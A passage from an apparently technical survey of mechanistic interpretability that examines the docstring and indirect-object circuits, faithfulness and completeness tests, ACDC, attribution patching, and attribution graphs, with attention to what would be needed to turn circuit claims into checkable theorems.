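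These numbers are all illustrative, not measurements from a real model. The guarantee is sensitive to both $D$ and context length. If $D$ is 5 instead of 10, the guaranteed attention weight falls to about 0.13, and the head's contribution could be as low as $-9.5$. If $D$ stays at 10 but the context grows to 8,192 tokens, the guaranteed contribution drops from 7.1 to about 2.6. To keep the same attention weight, the score gap has to grow with the logarithm of the context length.

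This domain contains more than $10^{4800}$ sequences, too many to check one by one. But in the idealized two-layer model, the matching term depends only on pairs of tokens. A program could check every pair for the smallest gap between a token's match with itself and its match with another token, then subtract the worst case for the remaining terms in the attention score. The result would be a sound lower bound on $D$, though perhaps too low to be useful.

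A real model also has layer normalization, and its previous-token head sometimes attends elsewhere, so $g$ and $c$ aren't fixed numbers either. A proof must use their worst values over the domain. $R$ is probably the hardest to bound because it includes every other path through the model.

The experiments on trained models described above estimate related quantities but do not bound $D$, $g$, $c$ or $R$ over such a domain. The eigenvalue test summarizes a matrix. The prefix-matching score is an average attention weight, and it can be 0.978 even if the head gives the target no attention in about 2% of cases. Ablation and causal scrubbing measure average changes in loss. Work on certified attention patterns tries to provide the kind of guarantee that $D$ requires.

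A solver can check some other circuits directly if researchers first simplify the model and restrict the domain. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) did this at GPT-2 scale for a circuit that closes quotation marks. It removed normalization, replaced selected heads with programs, and restricted the domain to 1,280 prompts.

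## The docstring circuit: evidence from activation patching

In the docstring circuit, an induction head performs one step of a longer computation. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, found the circuit in a small open-source language model with four layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. They traced it almost entirely by activation patching, then ablated every head outside it to see how much of the behaviour remained. Other researchers have since run harder tests on the circuit, and it did worse on them.

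### Predicting the next argument

A docstring is text inside a Python function that documents the function. In one common style, each argument gets a line that starts with `:param` and the argument's name, and the lines follow the order of the arguments in the function's definition. If the arguments are `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the docstring has already described `load` and `size`, the name after the third `:param` should be `files`. Heimersheim and Janiak filled such prompts with random words, so that meaning couldn't help the model predict the name. It still predicted the right name about 75% of the time.

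The docstring task came from a search through code for places where the four-layer model did much better than a similar three-layer one. The extra layer may not be essential, since three-layer models with MLP layers were later found to do the task too.

A model could predict `files` in several ways. It could look up the last documented name, `size`, in the definition and predict the name that follows it there. It could count lines and predict the third argument after the third `:param`. Or it could rule out the arguments that have already appeared twice and predict the earliest of the rest. Heimersheim and Janiak are quite certain that this model does both the lookup and the line counting to some degree, although either would be enough.

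To isolate the lookup, they added arguments to the definition so that the other methods give wrong answers. An altered prompt looks something like this:

```
def port(self, text, node, load, size, files, last):
    """river table

    :param load: green lamp
    :param size: quiet road
    :param
```

Counting lines now gives `load`, the third argument after `self`. Ruling out repeats leaves `text`, `node`, `files` and `last`, and a preference for earlier names would pick `text`. Only the lookup gives `files`. On these prompts the model's accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 17% for chance. The logit difference between the right name and the highest-scoring wrong one averaged only 0.5.

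So the circuit explains how the model does the lookup on a rather odd kind of prompt. The patching experiments don't show how much the lookup contributes to the 75% on ordinary docstrings.

### Tracing the names with three corruptions

Most of the published experiments use noising. Each experiment measured the change in logit difference on 50 random prompts. Heimersheim and Janiak first patched the residual stream at every layer and position to find where the relevant information was, then patched individual heads to find which ones moved it. In a reply to a reader, they said they ran nearly all the experiments in both directions and published the plots that contained all the information.

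The corrupted prompts kept the docstring's format and changed only argument names, so the experiments show how the model selects among names, but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

To trace the answer, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced `files` in the definition with a random word. Overwriting the residual stream at that position destroyed performance at every depth up to the last layer. After the last layer, only the final `:param` mattered, so some head in that layer must copy the answer there. Patching heads one at a time pointed to 3.0 and 3.6, which they call argument mover heads. Both attend from the final `:param` to all the arguments in the definition, but about twice as much to the right one.

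These heads need information that identifies `files` as the right argument. Replacing `load` and `size` in the definition showed that they rely mostly on `size` and only slightly on `load`. In layer 1, head 1.4 copies information about `size` from its own position to the comma after it, and in layer 2, head 2.0 copies that information from the comma to `files`. The residual stream at `files` then also carries the name that came before it. Both heads spread their attention over the last few tokens, so the researchers call them fuzzy previous-token heads.

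The last corruption replaced `load` and `size` in the docstring and left the definition alone. `load` didn't matter. Head 1.4 again carried the information about `size`, moving it directly to the final `:param` in layer 1. This time the head acted as an induction head. From the final `:param`, it attended to `size` because `size` came right after the previous `:param`.

The table shows where each piece of information affects the answer.

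| Stage | `size` from the definition | `size` from the docstring | `files` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | at `size` | at `size` | at `files` |
| After layer 1 | mostly at the comma after `size` | at the final `:param` | at `files` |
| After layer 2 | at `files` | at the final `:param` | at `files` |
| After layer 3 | at the final `:param` | at the final `:param` | at the final `:param` |

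Before layer 3, the final `:param` carries the name of the last documented argument, and each argument in the definition carries the name of the argument before it. The argument movers use the last documented name in their queries and the preceding names in their keys. They attend to the argument whose preceding name matches the last documented one, and copy that argument.

This can be written in the notation used for induction heads. Suppose each head attends only to the position described above, and ignore layer normalization and all the other heads. With $e_{\text{size}}$ for the embedding of `size`, the matching term in head 3.0's attention score for `files` is

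$$\big(W_{OV}^{1.4}\, e_{\text{size}}\big)^\top\, W_{QK}^{3.0}\, \big(W_{OV}^{2.0}\, W_{OV}^{1.4}\, e_{\text{size}}\big)$$

For `last`, the key would contain $e_{\text{files}}$ instead, because `files` is the name before `last`. The explanation requires matching pairs of names to score higher than mismatched ones. One could check this in the weights for every pair of words, much as one can for a simple induction head, but the published evidence comes from patching and attention patterns.

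### Heads that the corruptions didn't reveal

The docstring corruption couldn't reveal the previous-token head that supplies head 1.4's keys, because the relevant output of the previous-token head depends on `:param`, which is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. To find this head, Heimersheim and Janiak ran an extra experiment in which they replaced the second `param`, and they looked through the attention patterns in layer 0. They chose head 0.2, but are less confident about it than about the other heads.

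The choice of replacement word also affects the results. The researchers once swapped `param` for `arg`, assuming the two were equivalent, and got confusing results because head 0.2 treats `param` specially.

Simple induction also fails to explain why head 1.4 attends much more to `size`, the more recent name, than to `load`. Both names follow a `:param`, so a simple induction head should attend to them equally. The model's positional embeddings, which are vectors that encode each token's position, don't seem to explain the difference either, because swapping those of the two names barely changed the head's attention.

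The position signal seems to come from head 0.4 instead, through the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A head that scores all visible positions equally gives each one a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$. The start token's weight is 5% at position 20 and 2.5% at position 40, so later heads can read the position from how much of the start token is in the output. Head 0.4 behaves roughly like this, though it gives the start token much more weight than the others. When the researchers swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at `load` and `size`, head 1.4's preference reversed. I count this among the better-supported details of the circuit, since they tested the rival explanation directly and it failed.

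Two more heads support the circuit. Head 0.5 affects the logit difference by up to 1.1, but it does little beyond transforming the embedding of the current token. Forcing it to attend only to that token reduced the logit difference by less than 0.1. Head 1.2 slightly reduces the argument movers' attention to names in the docstring, which makes the model less likely to repeat `size`, but its effect at those positions is only about 0.12.

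### Head 1.4 has more than two roles

Head 1.4 acts as a previous-token head in the definition and an induction head in the docstring. To see what determines which role it plays, Heimersheim and Janiak gave the model short prompts with the same special token before and after three random words. A pure induction head would attend from the second special token to the first of the three words, and a pure previous-token head would attend from it to the last.

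With `param` as the special token, head 1.4 behaved like an induction head. With a comma, it attended to the comma and a few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the start token, which the researchers interpret as inactivity. The head's behaviour also depends on other tokens. If an equals sign replaces the last of the three words, the head seems to do induction even from a comma. This may help with default values such as `size=None`.

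A follow-up study in November 2023 looked at the head across the model's training distribution. It sampled 5,000 prompts and sorted about 5 million rows of attention, where each row shows how the head distributes its attention from one position. A row counted as classified only if simple, predefined behaviours accounted for at least 95% of it. In the largest group of rows, the head attended to recent tokens. The second largest group was inactive, and the third fit no category. For two kinds of line break with indentation, about 87% of rows fit no category. In many of these, the head probably attends from one indented line break to an earlier one with more indentation.

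The study then built prompts for three of the behaviours and forced the head to attend only to the start token at the relevant position.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct before | Correct after | Probability of right token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

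The same ablation at other positions had little effect, so the model seems to use each behaviour where it appears. The study made no real progress on how the head's weights produce these behaviours. A label like "induction head" therefore describes head 1.4 only on a particular set of prompts, and any theorem about the head would need to specify those prompts.

### Eight heads on their own

For the final check, Heimersheim and Janiak kept eight heads (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6) and resample-ablated the rest. They also tried adding heads to the circuit and removing heads from the full model.

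| Heads left intact | Right argument predicted |
|---|---|
| Eight-head circuit | 42% |
| Circuit plus 1.0 | 48% |
| Circuit plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
| Full model without 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |
| Chance | 17% |

The eight heads reach 42% accuracy, compared with 17% for chance and 56% for the full model. They recover about 64% of the model's improvement over chance, since $(42-17)/(56-17) \approx 0.64$, which is evidence that they carry much of the relevant information. Heimersheim and Janiak are more cautious and write that the circuit recovers only "up to half of the model performance", though they don't give the formula behind that figure.

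The 11-head circuit answers 29 of the 50 prompts correctly (58%), one more than the full model's 28 (56%). These accuracy figures don't show how many prompts both get right. The overlap could be as small as $29 + 28 - 50 = 7$ prompts, in which case either the circuit or the model, but not both, would be right on each of the other 43. The real overlap is probably much larger.

A faithful circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes. A program that always gave the right argument would score 100% but would poorly describe a model that fails 44% of the time. The 72% result shows that heads 0.0 and 2.2 lower the model's accuracy on this task, so a circuit can gain accuracy by omitting them, even though they are part of what the model computes.

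The added heads raise a similar concern. Heads 1.0 and 2.3 seem to matter only when most of the model is ablated, so they may be making up for damage from the ablation. Heimersheim and Janiak also reported these heads because they improved the score, and this criterion favours heads that help with the task over heads that make the circuit behave like the model.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found a clearer case in the GPT-2 small circuit that identifies who receives an object in a sentence. On two variants of the usual prompts, the circuit was nearly always right and consistently outperformed the full model. The paper treats this as evidence that the circuit is not faithful on those variants, which seems right.

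The final check also tested whole heads at all positions, so it would not detect a head that sent the right information along the wrong path. Heimersheim and Janiak list testing the individual connections and applying causal scrubbing as future work.

### Testing the connections

Testing the connections requires an explicit list of them. *Docstring official*, part of the AutoCircuit software library for circuit experiments, contains two versions of the circuit, one listing the 11 heads and the other listing about two dozen connections, such as the one from head 2.0 to the keys of head 3.0. Heimersheim defined these connections, but the token positions are based partly on the programmer's later interpretation of the post. Heimersheim looked over that interpretation briefly and called it reasonable.

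The list of connections leaves out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which the other version includes, and it has no connections into the queries or keys of head 1.4. It therefore omits the step that determines where this induction head attends. That step depends mostly on `:param` and on position, which stay the same when only argument names change, so a test that changes only names can't detect the omission.

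Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran statistical tests on a version of the docstring circuit made of connections. If the circuit and the model were equivalent, each should get the higher logit difference on about half of the inputs. The circuit had the higher difference on only 10%. This result is compatible with the 58% result because the circuit and the measure are both different, but it shows that the 58% figure is weak evidence about the circuit's connections.

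When Shi and colleagues also removed the circuit, the remainder's performance was still related to the full model's ($p = 0.01$), so some task-relevant information travels outside the circuit. However, the circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the model's connections. Removing it did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it, but not significantly more than removing a random set drawn from the whole model.

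The paper reports conflicting results on whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections. Its main results list the circuit as passing the test for this, but an appendix reports that the circuit fails and that fewer than half of its connections matter significantly.

These tests average over inputs or count them. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked instead for the worst cases. They measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as the circuit gives less probability to tokens that are likely under the model. They tested a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, first allowing any combination and then requiring that the two prompts differ only in argument names.

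| KL divergence (nats) | Any combination | Only argument names differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.91 | 1.38 |
| 95th percentile | 6.66 | 3.29 |
| 99th percentile | 8.03 | 4.57 |
| Maximum found | 12.07 | 9.97 |

If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 1.38 would mean that the circuit gives that token a probability of about 25%, and a divergence of 9.97 would mean about 0.005%.

In the worst pair, the model correctly predicted `old` and the circuit predicted `file`, which appeared only in the corrupted prompt. Seven of the ten worst pairs used that same corrupted prompt, whose arguments include `file`, `filename` and `files`. The circuit also failed badly on ordinary inputs in the matched pairs, which may be a fairer test than arbitrary combinations because Heimersheim and Janiak found the circuit with more closely matched prompts. In one matched pair, the model correctly predicted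 `values` and the circuit predicted `server`, which the docstring had already described. The researchers couldn't confirm any general explanation for which docstring prompts fail.

They also proved a result about what such a sample can guarantee. Take $n$ independent draws and let $\hat{x}_p$ be the $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$-th smallest, a value slightly above the sample's own $p$-th percentile. The probability that it is at least as large as the true percentile $x_p$ is

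$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n, p\big)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. For example, 1,049 draws are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence when $\epsilon = 0.005$. The guarantee limits how often the circuit can fail badly. It sets no limit on how badly it can fail in the remaining 1% of cases.

More recent work has used the docstring task without re-examining this circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, and docstring completion is one of its four tasks. It uses GPT-2 small and models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with up to 4 billion parameters, so its results don't show whether the heads in the four-layer model do what Heimersheim and Janiak describe.

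### Turning the circuit into a theorem

The table applies the six requirements for a checkable claim to the original study.

| Part of the claim | What the study used | What a theorem would need |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Eight or 11 whole heads in the four-layer model | One fixed set of heads or connections, with exact weights |
| Domain | 50 random prompts per experiment | A word list, a template and every permitted filling |
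| Property | Right argument predicted; logit difference | A stated relation between the circuit's output and the model's |
| Removal | Other heads take their values from a corrupted prompt | A rule that assigns a corrupted prompt to each clean one |
| Permitted error | None stated | A maximum distance or a minimum rate of agreement |
| Checker | Experiments on sampled prompts | Exhaustive enumeration or sound bounds |

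The direction of the final check is also open to interpretation. Heimersheim and Janiak describe ablating all the other heads, which suggests a run on the clean prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, instead classify it as copying the circuit's clean activations into a run on a corrupted prompt. In that version, the clean outputs of heads 3.0 and 3.6 would already reflect the effects of all the earlier heads, so the score would provide little evidence about heads 1.4 and 2.0. Miller and colleagues find more generally that small changes in the ablation method can considerably change a circuit's faithfulness score.

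The model fails to predict the right argument on 44% of the sampled altered prompts, so the natural theorem that it always predicts correctly on such prompts is false. It is also false that the version made of connections stays close to the model on every matched pair, since any upper bound on the KL divergence must be at least 9.97 nats.

A claim about the rate of agreement is more promising. Let $X$ be a finite set of prompts, and let $r(x)$ be the corrupted prompt assigned to $x$. Write $g(x)$ for the argument name the model scores highest and $c(x, r(x))$ for the one the circuit scores highest. The claim is that they agree on at least a fraction $q$ of the prompts:

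$$\frac{\big|\{x \in X : c(x, r(x)) = g(x)\}\big|}{|X|} \;\ge\; q$$

This criterion counts shared mistakes as agreement, so a circuit can't satisfy it just by being better at the task. If only `load`, `size` and `files` vary, and they are replaced with three different names from a list of 100 words, there are 970,200 prompts, few enough to run them all through a model this small. If all six arguments vary, there are about 860 billion, and a proof would probably need bounds that cover many prompts at once.

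A proof about the docstring circuit would need bounds that nobody has published. It would need to bound the attention that head 1.4 gives to `size` from the comma and from the final `:param`, and the attention that head 2.0 gives to the comma from `files`. It would also need bounds on the gap between the right argument's attention score and every other token's in heads 3.0 and 3.6, on what all the other heads add to the logits, and on how much layer normalization rescales them.

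These bounds leave little room for error. If an argument mover gives the right argument twice as much attention as another, their scores differ by only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, compared with the gap of 10 in the illustrative induction example. If all five other arguments get half as much attention as the right one, the right one gets two sevenths of the attention paid to arguments. On a prompt where the model's margin is 0.5, the circuit's logits must stay within 0.25 of the model's to guarantee the same prediction.

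The model has no MLP layers, which makes it easier to bound than most. But head 3.0 depends on head 2.0, which depends on head 1.4, so any looseness in the bound for an early head carries over into the bounds for later heads.

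## Circuits found in larger pretrained models

The docstring circuit is in a small model with no MLP layers. Researchers have also looked for circuits in ordinary pretrained models, and much of the early work used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads and an MLP in every layer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a circuit for working out which of two people receives an object. Since 2025 much of the work has moved to larger models and to units much smaller than a head.

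### The indirect object circuit

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is the indirect object, Mary, rather than the subject, John, whose name appears twice. Wang and colleagues built prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

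Ranking the right name above one other name is a fairly easy test, and the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The gap may come from different prompts or stricter scoring, and a checkable claim would have to specify both the prompts and the scoring method.

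A simple algorithm solves the task. It lists the names, drops any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attribute a similar algorithm to 26 of the model's 144 heads, and sort those 26 into seven classes.

| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Token after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to that token |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Attend to the token after the first "John" and signal where the first one was |
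| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal where it was |
| S-inhibition heads | Last token | Read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
| Negative name movers | Last token | Lower the logits of names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Last token | Take over when the name movers are missing |

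The team worked backward from the logits by path patching, which meant replacing one head's direct contribution to a later component with its contribution when the sentence contains three unrelated names. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large positive effect on the logits, and the team called them name movers. The team then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Next, they looked for heads that affect the S-inhibition heads' values.

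The researchers also tested what the name movers do. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, but a certificate would need a bound that holds for the worst prompt. To test copying, they passed vectors for many names through each head's OV circuit and on to the logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

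The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its earlier position, and the position matters more. When the researchers altered only the position signal from the induction and duplicate-token heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept its position, it fell less than 8% as much. So these induction heads signal the position of an earlier token instead of predicting the next one. Two of them also pass the usual tests of prefix matching and copying on random tokens, so those tests don't show what the heads do in this circuit.

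### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit $C$ alone by mean-ablating every head outside it. They took the averages over sentences with three different names, because an average over IOI prompts would still encode that a name repeats. Let $F(C)$ be the circuit's average logit difference and $F(M)$ the full model's.

The faithfulness test compares the circuit's average logit difference with the model's. The circuit's average is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it reaches 87% of the model's value. Like the docstring scores, this figure depends on the ablation method. Because the test averages over prompts before comparing, errors can also cancel. A circuit whose logit difference is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half would get a perfect score.

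Completeness is much more demanding. If one removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still perform alike:

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, took over. A circuit that leaves out these backups can look faithful until someone removes the name movers. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, produced this redundancy, but they didn't test the idea.

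The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and more if token positions are treated separately, so the researchers could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A greedy search, which picked heads one by one to maximize the difference, found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence.) These subsets show that the circuit is not complete at any useful tolerance. Most of them mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what they had in common.

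Minimality requires each component to matter in at least one setting. For each component, the researchers looked for a set of other heads they could remove first so that removing the component would then change the result. Every component passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference, or roughly 0.04.

They also scored a simpler circuit that omits the backup and negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model, compared with 0.46 for the complete 26-head circuit. Judged on faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would therefore rank higher, even though it leaves out known parts of the computation. Tests on random subsets showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, while the greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

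Knowing that the model relies on repetition, Wang and colleagues made both names occur twice by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence about the gift. The model then preferred the subject on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When they added another "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The results matched their prediction, though they concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. They also don't fully understand the failure, because the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well, and their analysis doesn't cover this behavior.

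The explanation also leaves out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do and what the MLPs and layer normalization contribute. Performance stayed good when the team removed any single MLP layer other than the first, but collapsed when they removed all the layers after the first. The 26 heads do the task only with the MLPs running, so a theorem about the circuit would have to include those layers. For lack of time, the team also didn't check the weights to see whether the duplicate-token heads detect repeats and the induction heads match keys as claimed.

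### A model that needs only two heads

GPT-2's circuit looks complicated for such a simple rule. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on only a simplified version of the task. Each input has three names between a start and an end marker. The model must output "John" after "John Mary Mary" and "Mary" after "John Mary John". With six names, there are $6 \times 5 \times 2 = 60$ possible inputs.

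A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads and the same number of parameters, it got every input right. Write $a$ for the direction of the right name and $b$ for that of the wrong one. The first head writes something close to $a+b$ and the second something close to $a-b$, so

$$(a+b)+(a-b)=2a$$

and the wrong name cancels. The split isn't quite this clean, as Adhikari points out, because the second head's output also has a component along $a+b$.

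Every training batch contained all 60 inputs, so the experiment doesn't test generalization. The model's correct answers on all 60 verify its behaviour on those inputs, but the explanation in terms of $a+b$ and $a-b$ is still approximate.

The result also shows that the basic rule needs neither several layers nor 26 heads when the names always occupy the same positions. GPT-2 has to handle sentences with different structures and much other text. Adhikari argues that the pressure to do many tasks may make circuits in pretrained models more complex than any one task requires. That's plausible, but these experiments didn't test it because they didn't vary the number of tasks. The trained one-head model failed, but that doesn't prove that one head can't do the task. A two-layer model with one head per layer learned another solution, which depends heavily on composition through queries and values.

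### Automating the search with ACDC

Tracing 26 heads by hand took a lot of patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). A researcher still has to choose the task, the prompts and the units, and to interpret whatever comes out. The algorithm then works as follows:

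1. Pair each prompt $x_i$ that shows the behaviour with a corrupted prompt $x_i'$ that doesn't.
2. Write the model as a graph $G$, in which connections link heads, MLPs, the input and the output. Start with a copy, $H$, that has every connection.
3. Visit the components in order from the output back to the input. For each connection into a component, temporarily replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, and call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
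4. Measure the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph. Remove the connection for good if

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

5. When every component has had its turn, the connections still in $H$ are the circuit.

The threshold $\tau$ limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but the resulting bound for the final circuit is too loose to be useful. The divergence starts at zero, so after $n$ removals it is below $n\tau$ on the prompts used. In one docstring run, ACDC removed 1,343 connections with $\tau = 0.095$, which gives a bound of about 128 nats, while the measured divergence was 1.2 nats.

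Because ACDC works by noising, it can also miss redundant components. When either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, ACDC discards the first one it tests and keeps the other. The resulting circuit can be faithful but incomplete, and the search order determines which head it contains.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's results with circuits that people had found by hand. For the docstring task they got the following.

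| Circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC using logit difference, $\tau = 0.067$ | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Eight hand-found heads, with all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Connections chosen by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The 34-connection circuit contains five of the eight heads that Heimersheim and Janiak identified, plus head 1.0 from their larger circuit. Like the hand-chosen circuit, it omits heads 0.2 and 0.4. The two circuits are strikingly similar overall, so the methods largely agree on which connections matter most, but neither circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Both have a clearly negative logit difference, which means that on average they favour a wrong name where the full model favours the right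 one.

ACDC did well on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On IOI, with 50 prompts from a single template, it found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, but no negative name movers. Lowering the threshold added those, along with many heads that the original study hadn't listed. It's hard to tell whether these extra heads are ACDC's errors or omissions from the original circuit because, as Conmy and colleagues warn, circuits found by hand aren't a fully reliable standard for comparison.

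To get around this, they also tested ACDC on two small transformers compiled from known programs, whose true circuits aren't in doubt. Its success depended on the choice of ablation. With zero ablation, it recovered both circuits perfectly, but with corrupted activations, it scored 0.68 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about chance.

### Estimating effects with gradients

ACDC tests connections one at a time, and some of its larger GPT-2 runs took several hours. Gradient-based methods estimate all the effects together. For a component $C$ and a performance measure $F$, the estimate is

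$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(C(x_i)-C(x_i')\big)^{\top}\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|$$

The first factor is how much the component's output differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. The second is how sensitive the measure is to small changes in that output. Without the absolute value, this is attribution patching. It needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, however many components the model has.

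The estimate assumes the rest of the model is linear, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-3)$, where $a$ is 2 on the clean prompt and 6 on the corrupted one. The slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but replacing 2 with 6 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 3. Gradients are good for picking candidates, which researchers then have to test with real interventions.

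In Conmy and colleagues' main comparison, a method of this kind recovered the hand-found connections less well than ACDC on docstrings, Greater-Than and IOI. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), a follow-up by Conmy and two colleagues, soon reported the opposite result. The same linear reasoning has since become central to work on much larger models, where researchers apply it to units finer than whole heads.

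### Attribution graphs and replacement models

A single head or MLP layer takes part in many unrelated behaviours, and individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore broke the MLPs' computation into features, learned units that are mostly inactive and often have a recognizable meaning. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

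The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

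Training rewards the transcoder for matching the true output $y^\ell$ and penalizes it for using many features at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

Putting these imitations in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by testing only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku.

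A replacement model that matches the original's output only half the time is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add an error term, $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, that supplies whatever the transcoder missed. They also freeze the attention patterns and the division in layer normalization at their values on that prompt. The local model then gives exactly the original's output, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that it does so only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

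The exact match is not evidence that the features are right. If the transcoder produced only zeros, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs, and the match would still be exact. The features should be judged by how much of the computation passes through them rather than through the error terms.

An attribution graph represents this computation. Its nodes are input tokens, active features, error terms and possible output tokens. When the nonlinear steps are frozen, the effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times a weight, $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, and the incoming effects add up to the total input of $t$. Researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

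For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph of Haiku shows parallel paths that together give 95. One computes the last digit from features for numbers ending in 6 and 9, while others approximate the sum.

### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, which may work differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features inside the original and checked whether the effects matched the graph. They typically flipped the sign of a group of features' activations, injected the result over a range of layers and kept the attention patterns fixed.

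When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 plus 9, which fits the two paths. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise treating such arithmetic with some skepticism.

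These tests are coarse. They usually change several features at once, and the team chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A successful test shows that the features can push the output in the predicted direction, but it doesn't confirm every weight in the graph.

Broader checks gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. The researchers also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects had similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

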